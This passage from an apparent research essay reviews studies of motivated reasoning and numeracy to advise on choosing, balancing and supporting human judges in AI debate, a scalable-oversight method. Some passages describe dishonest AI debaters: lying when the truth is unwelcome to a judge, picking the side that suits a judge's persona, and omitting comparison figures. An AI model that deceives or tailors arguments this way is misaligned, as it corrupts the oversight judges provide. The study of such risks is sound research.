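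Careless agreement alone could produce a funnel. In the larger of the two 17-issue samples, people who found randomly generated sentences profound were more likely to accept the Big Bang (a correlation of 0.20) and less likely to reject detox treatments (−0.43). Some of them were probably agreeing with whatever they read, which would narrow the gap among low scorers and make low-scoring Republicans appear to accept evolution. Pennycook and colleagues kept 453 people in this sample who had failed an attention check, and all three opposite-direction results come from it. However, they report similar correlations with and without these people, and the gap also grew on some issues in the smaller sample, which excluded inattentive participants.

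Finally, education may raise people's confidence faster than their knowledge, leading them to take firmer positions. Drummond and Fischhoff cite two studies in which the partisan gap was also wider among people who merely thought they knew more, which greater skill at defending a position would not explain.

Pennycook and colleagues describe an experiment by van der Linden and others that began with the usual pattern, in which liberals and conservatives disagree more about climate change the more educated they are. When participants learned how widely climate scientists agree, both groups became more accepting of climate change, whatever their education. If educated partisans were unusually good at explaining away evidence, they would be expected to be unusually hard to persuade.

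### What a survey would need to measure

To separate these explanations, researchers would have to measure verbal ability, numeracy and political knowledge in the same people and test each one's effect while holding the others constant. They would also need to start following those people before an issue became partisan, because a single survey cannot show whether party shaped belief or belief shaped party. The next table lists further measurements and what each explanation predicts.

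| Explanation | What to measure | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Hearing more from one's own side | News sources, and knowledge of each party's position | The gap stops growing with skill among people with similar exposure |
| More consistent political views | The same identity questions on two occasions | Correcting for unreliable answers reduces the growth |
| Better understanding of questions | Statements worded in both directions, and attention checks | The growth depends on the wording and shrinks among attentive people |
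| Greater confidence | Confidence as well as actual knowledge | The gap follows confidence more closely than test scores |
| Skilled defence of an identity | Prior beliefs, and responses to identical new evidence | Skilled people respond more one-sidedly even when the other factors are equal |

Issues on which the parties do not differ would serve as a control. If a supposed effect of party loyalty also appeared on those issues, as it did with acupuncture, something other than loyalty would have to explain it.

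Only the last row concerns how people process evidence, and testing it requires an experiment. Stagnaro and colleagues ran one on a national sample and found that the gap between partisans was no wider among more skilled participants.

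## What the findings mean for choosing and helping judges in AI debates

The people in the table and argument experiments worked alone, and nobody told them when they had made a mistake. A judge in an AI debate hears two systems try to expose each other's errors. Judges may also earn a bonus for accuracy, and some will rule on questions with no agreed answer. Some of these differences should make the bias weaker than in the laboratory, and others could make it stronger.

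### How judging a debate differs from reading a table

Hearing the other side should weaken judges' bias in reading data. On Kahan and colleagues' account, numerate people miss an unwelcome answer because they never do the calculation. In a debate, the opposing system can do it for them, so they only have to accept the result. Gustafsson and colleagues found that many people accept an uncongenial result once they can see the percentages. If selective checking is why more numerate people show more bias, rebuttals should remove most of that extra bias.

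However, rebuttals could strengthen the bias in judging arguments, as the criticisms and replies apparently did in the 1979 death-penalty experiment. A debate gives every judge a ready-made objection to any argument they dislike. This might narrow the difference between knowledgeable people and others, but only by making the others equally one-sided.

Bonuses for accuracy should weaken the bias, though the table experiments suggest only a modest reduction. Bonuses also leave judges open to other influences. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, offered 369 judges an extra 50 cents for identifying the culprit in a detective story, and rhetorical tricks such as jargon and padding still moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them. Paying a bonus also requires knowing the right answer, so designers can offer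 one only on questions they could have settled without the debate or whose answers will emerge later.

People who regularly judge AI debates would get more practice than people who answer a single survey question, and that might help. But *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judicial decisions, reports that controlled experiments have found confirmation bias in professional magistrates as well as jurors.

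The bias should be stronger when a question has no agreed answer. Kunda argues that people need respectable justifications for the conclusions they want, and a vague question offers more of them. There is little direct evidence, because researchers who test debate usually avoid such questions. Carro and colleagues explain that people hold strong beliefs about divisive political topics, but those topics often have no objective answer against which to score a judge. The nearest evidence comes from studies in which people rate arguments, where the bias is easy to reproduce.

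### Debate experiments that recorded what judges believed

Two experiments have systematically tested debate on people with opposing beliefs, which nobody had done when Irving and Askell asked in 2019 how to tell good judges from bad ones. Both compared debate with consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer and is wrong half the time.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) recruited 68 Americans to act as judges: 34 with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, who thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks did not work. The judges decided whether factual claims about the disease were true, once before and again after three rounds of argument in which they could question the AI systems.

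Carro and colleagues chose topics that few people have strong feelings about, such as supersonic aircraft and nuclear fusion. They first asked each judge a general question, such as whether anyone has built a reliable supersonic aircraft. The judge then chose between two more specific statements, one that fitted the correct general belief and one that fitted the mistaken belief. The next table shows the accuracy of both sets of judges.

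| Judges | Protocol | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream on COVID-19 | Debate | 64.2% | 71.1% | +6.9 |
| Sceptical on COVID-19 | Debate | 62.0% | 69.0% | +7.0 |
| Mainstream on COVID-19 | Single adviser | 63.4% | 55.9% | −7.5 |
| Sceptical on COVID-19 | Single adviser | 59.3% | 64.3% | +5.0 |
| Correct general belief | Debate | 61.7% | 70.2% | +8.5 |
| Mistaken general belief | Debate | 20.0% | 44.4% | +24.4 |
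| Correct general belief | Single adviser | 60.4% | 58.3% | −2.1 |
| Mistaken general belief | Single adviser | 37.5% | 34.4% | −3.1 |

Rahman and colleagues report that debate helped mainstream judges more than sceptics. Final accuracy was higher after debate than after consultancy by 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 points for sceptics. But debate improved both groups by 7 points. The contrast comes from consultancy, which made mainstream judges worse, and that difference between the groups could be due to chance (p = 0.13).

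The comparison between the two protocols also favours debate unfairly. All 68 judges did the consultancy sessions first, and the researchers then chose 51 of them for the debates, partly because they had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. This does not affect the improvement from before to after a debate, but judges chosen this way may be unusually open to argument.

The two groups were almost equally accurate at the start, so the claims cannot have divided them much, and the experiment is a weak test of the congeniality effect. It is better evidence about stubbornness. Judges who were wrong switched 75% of the time when the single adviser argued for the truth. Judges who were right gave up the correct answer about half the time when the adviser argued for the falsehood. If anything, these people were too easily moved, which is not what we would expect from disconfirmation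 bias.

The experiment by Carro and colleagues comes closer to measuring congeniality, because the correct statement always fitted one general belief and conflicted with the other. Before the debate, judges with the correct belief were 42 points more accurate than judges with the mistaken one. After it, the gap was 26 points. When judges heard from a single adviser instead, the gap barely changed, from 23 points to 24.

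The 16-point reduction has a margin of error of about 19 points, with fewer than 50 judges in each group. Judges who began at 20% also had little room to get worse. The overall improvement from debate, from 41.3% to 57.6%, is statistically significant (p = 0.028), but it also started from an unusually low point. The debate judges finished 9 points ahead of the consultancy judges, with a margin of error of about 15 points.

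Few people would lose friends for doubting that fusion works, so these judges were probably relying on prior beliefs rather than defending a group. The result gives some reason to think debate can correct mistakes that come from trusting prior beliefs, but leaves open whether it also corrects mistakes that come from group loyalty. Neither experiment reports results by numeracy or political knowledge, so neither tests the amplification claim.

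### Whether knowledgeable people are harder for AI to persuade

Experiments on AI persuasion are much larger, and one of them reports results by how much participants knew about the issue. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had people in Britain discuss policy by text with an AI system or a human persuader. The human persuaders included world champion debaters, and AI was more persuasive than every group. Its advantage was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 points among people who knew more (p < 0.001).

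The figures are for knowledge of the particular issue, and a general political quiz might give a different result. They also measure AI's lead over human persuaders, so a smaller lead among knowledgeable people could mean that these people resist AI or that human persuaders do relatively well with them. Either way, the difference is small and gives designers little reason to select or reject judges for what they know.

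The same experiments fit the evidence against backlash. Among people who initially opposed the position they were hearing, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group. But those conversations had only one persuader, whereas in a debate both sides could use the same persuasive skill.

In experiments with 76,977 people, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, found that AI was most persuasive when it filled the conversation with facts and evidence. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The methods that made AI more persuasive also made its claims less accurate. The published results don't separate people by numeracy, so they don't show whether numerate judges might be better at testing a stream of figures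 or might find it more convincing.

Effects measured in paid conversations may also overstate what happens elsewhere. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports that result from a field experiment. For debate, paid conversations are the better guide, because judges are also paid to read and respond.

### Choosing numerate judges

A debate designer usually cares more about how often judges are right than about the gap between their accuracy on congenial and uncongenial answers. The wider gap among numerate people in the original gun-control experiment is therefore not enough reason to avoid numerate judges. If half the judges are liberal and half conservative, and each answer is correct half the time, the expected improvement from choosing numerate judges is the average of the four published gains from numeracy (32, 21, 11 and 3 points), which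 is about 17 points. The margin of error is about 9 points if the errors in the four gains are independent.

The next table shows the results, calculated from the accuracies that the original regression equation predicts. The panel has two liberals and two conservatives, who vote independently, and a coin toss settles ties.

| | Less numerate | Numerate |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy of one judge | 39% | 56% |
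| Accuracy of a panel of four | 34% | 59% |
| Chance that a liberal and a conservative disagree | 49% | 58% |

Numerate judges are right 56% of the time and less numerate judges 39%, a gap of 17 points. Majority voting widens the gap to about 24 points, because it amplifies the voters' existing tendency to be right or wrong. An honest system would lose most debates before the less numerate judges, so training on their verdicts would push it towards falsehood. Training on the numerate judges' verdicts would push it towards honesty, but only weakly.

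Choosing more numerate judges increases disagreement between the two political sides and gives a dishonest system more to gain from knowing a judge's politics. If the system lied only when the truth was politically unwelcome to the judge, the original figures suggest that less numerate judges would be right about 27% of the time and numerate judges 33%. Numerate judges still do no worse in this case, but the margin of error on the difference is about 13 points, so they could be slightly less accurate.

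If Stagnaro and colleagues are right, greater numeracy does not widen the gap between congenial and uncongenial answers. In their national sample, the same step up in numeracy raised accuracy by about 9 points, with a range of roughly 6 to 12, while the gap stayed at about 9 points. Both experiments support choosing numerate judges for questions like the table task, so a designer does not have to decide which one to believe.

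That last condition is important because the table task needs exactly the skill that a numeracy test measures. Numerate judges would probably help less in a debate about a witness's honesty or the meaning of a treaty. Rebuttals should help less numerate judges more than numerate ones, since a debater can do the calculation for them, and this would reduce the advantage of selecting for numeracy. Requiring a score of seven or more would also mean turning away nine applicants in ten, since only a tenth of the original participants scored that high.

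The case for using a political knowledge quiz to choose judges is weaker. Studies of political knowledge mostly measured how people rated arguments and whether their attitudes hardened, so they don't show a gain in accuracy that could offset any added bias.

This arithmetic does not apply to questions of value. Two judges may agree that a handgun ban reduced crime and still disagree about whether a city should adopt one, because one gives more weight to self-defence. Neither is making a mistake, so average accuracy has no meaning. Choosing numerate judges would then only change whose values count. A designer could give numerate judges the factual part of the question and a representative group the rest. But many disputes do not divide neatly, and deciding which facts are relevant can itself be a value judgement.

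### Balancing a panel by political side

Political balance does little to raise a group's average accuracy. Across the two original gun-control tables, numerate liberals averaged 59% accuracy and numerate conservatives 53%, so an evenly mixed group would average 56%.

Balancing a group of judges politically mainly makes its accuracy depend less on which answer is true. Numerate conservatives alone would reward honesty on one table, where their accuracy is 86%, and punish it on the other, where it is 20%. The mixed group's accuracy is 66% on the first table and 46% on the second. This is a considerable benefit for training, because a system cannot learn that one political side always wins. Balance cannot fix the remaining 20-point difference if people on both sides doubt that gun bans work, because adding more of each does not cancel the error they share.

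AI judges on the same panel can also share errors. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measures how strongly judges' errors are correlated, on a scale where 0 means independent and 1 means identical. If nine independent judges are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right 73% of the time. At a correlation of 0.95, which is typical of the panels built from copies of one model, Qwen3, the majority does barely better than a single judge. Errors were still correlated when panels mixed models from different companies.

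In a reanalysis, Carro and colleagues sorted human judges of the same debates into groups of three and counted their votes. After the debate, groups in which most members had begun with the correct general belief were right 83% of the time, against 42% for groups in which most had begun with the mistaken one. Debate improved accuracy in both kinds of group, but the group's make-up mattered more than the debate did. Discussing their verdicts did not make judges more accurate: accuracy was 63% before the discussion and 62% after. On this evidence, separate votes are just as good as discussion, and they are cheaper.

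### Recording beliefs and stating rates

A designer balancing a panel can use party as a convenient guide to what judges think, but the experiments on prior beliefs suggest also asking them about the specific factual question before the debate. Comparing each judge's answer with the verdict shows whether the debate changed the judge's mind or confirmed what the judge already believed. The designer can also check whether verdicts follow party among judges who began with the same belief.

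Judges can also report their confidence. In the debates run by Carro and colleagues, judgments were 61% accurate overall and 74% accurate when the judge's confidence was at least 75 out of 100. It is therefore reasonable to give confident votes more weight on unfamiliar scientific topics, but this would be riskier on political ones, where the strongest partisans may also be the most confident.

The records should stay hidden from the debaters. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) tested debates on subjective questions and found that when AI systems could choose a side, they tended to choose the one that suited the judge's persona, even over the one that matched their own prior beliefs. Tailoring arguments to the listener has so far had little effect on people, adding less than half a point of persuasion on average in the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. But training a debater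 against the same judges for a long time could teach it to tailor its arguments more effectively.

Requiring debaters to state rates instead of raw counts is the easiest change and is supported by the most direct evidence. The rule should also require any debater who gives a figure for one group to give the matching figure for the other. Otherwise a dishonest debater could truthfully say that crime increased in 75% of the cities with a ban and leave out that it increased in 84% of the cities without one. The opposing debater should supply the missing number anyway, but might not notice the omission.

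Rates help only when the figures are real, and persuasive AI systems make many false claims. Rahman and colleagues had their debaters cite sources, but they deliberately included misinformation in the pool of sources so that it resembled the open internet. A rule about rates therefore needs a way to check them.

### A debate experiment that would test amplification

A test of amplification needs a divisive political topic and a known correct answer. The table task provides both. An experimenter could give judges the gun-control table and have two AI systems argue about how to read it.

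At least a week before the debate, judges would report their party and their prior belief about gun control and take a numeracy test, so that the test could not put them in a calculating frame of mind. The experimenter would then randomly decide whether the correct answer suited each judge's side. The debaters should write at the same time, since *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* found that taking turns favours the second speaker. After three short rounds, the judge would say what the table shows and, separately, whether gun bans reduce crime. Asking both questions would identify judges who understand the table but answer from their general view of the subject.

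The competing explanations predict different results when a debater shows judges the calculation. If numerate people are more biased because they don't check welcome first impressions, bias should stop growing with numeracy. If they are more biased because they are good at attacking unwelcome arguments, bias should keep growing with numeracy, and the debate might even make it worse.

Judging by the precision that Stagnaro and colleagues achieved, the experiment would need about 2,100 judges to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap 10 points wider among people who score seven out of nine than among people who score three. Detecting a 5-point difference would take about 8,500. Testing whether a debate changes amplification by 10 points would also take about 8,500, because it requires a second group who read the table without a debate.

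If each judge read four debates, two congenial and two uncongenial, as few as a quarter of these numbers might be enough. That figure assumes that people with the same numeracy are equally biased. The debates would also need to cover four different political topics, since a judge who has seen one table explained would know how to read the next.

These samples are far larger than those in existing debate experiments. Carro and colleagues calculated that 200 people would be enough to detect whether the effect of prior belief varied between protocols, but they assumed a medium-sized interaction. In a simple design with two protocols and two beliefs, that would mean the gap between people with different beliefs was about 50 points larger under one protocol than the other, more than twice the amplification in the original table experiment. The larger samples are still affordable. Rahman and colleagues'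 sessions lasted about 11 minutes, so 2,100 judges would need fewer than 400 hours of paid time.

### Language models as substitutes for biased judges

Simulating the judges with a language model would be cheaper still, but it would work only if the model made the same mistakes as a partisan person, and for similar reasons.

In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) gave ten models the materials from four studies of political motivated reasoning. In one of those studies, people learned where the parties stood on an energy law and expected to justify either their party loyalty or their opinion. Those who expected to defend their party loyalty moved towards their party's position. The researchers did not assign the models an identity, and they compared how the models' average answers and people's average answers varied across each study's conditions.

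The models did not follow the human pattern. The highest correlation for any model on any study's main outcome was 0.53, and most were below 0.3, where 1 means that two sets of answers have the same order and 0 means that they are unrelated. The models' opinions also matched their own ratings of the arguments less closely than people's did. Seven of the ten models declined to answer so often that the researchers excluded them from at least one study, and the refusals depended on what information the model had seen. All ten are small or older models by the standards of late 2026, so current ones may behave differently.

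This result is not surprising, because a model without a political identity has no side to defend. Pate and colleagues contrast it with Dash and co-authors (2025), who gave models personas that included political affiliation and found behaviour resembling human motivated reasoning. But when Pate and colleagues added demographic personas to one of their four studies, the models still did not reproduce the human results.

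Even a successful imitation would be hard to interpret. A model told to answer as a conservative may produce what it has learned about how conservatives are supposed to answer, and its training data may well include articles about motivated numeracy. Assigning a persona can also damage reasoning for reasons unrelated to motives. In *Bias Runs Deep* (2023), telling a model it was a physically disabled person lowered its scores on reasoning tests by an average of 33% compared with an able-bodied persona.

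In their debate experiments, Carro and colleagues instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold the same mistaken general beliefs as some of their human judges. Debate raised the accuracy of the people with those beliefs from 20% to 44%, but lowered the model's from 13% to 8%. A designer who had tested only Claude would have concluded that debate entrenches false beliefs. As with people, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy, from 4% to 20%, so the conclusion would also have depended on which model the designer chose.

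Rahman and colleagues gave each AI judge the demographic details and COVID-19 beliefs of a real participant. After a debate, these judges were more accurate than the people they imitated (78.5% against 70.1% when the debaters knew the persona), but gave the same verdict as their human counterparts only 66% of the time. Two judges with those accuracies would agree about 61% of the time even if their errors were unrelated, so the models had captured little of what led each person to the wrong verdict. Models without personas agreed with people slightly more often, at 68%.

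Simulated judges can still help researchers prepare an experiment. Liu and colleagues had six models judge each manipulated debate and kept only the debates that swayed at least one model in the intended direction and none in the opposite direction. They then tested the manipulations on paid human judges.
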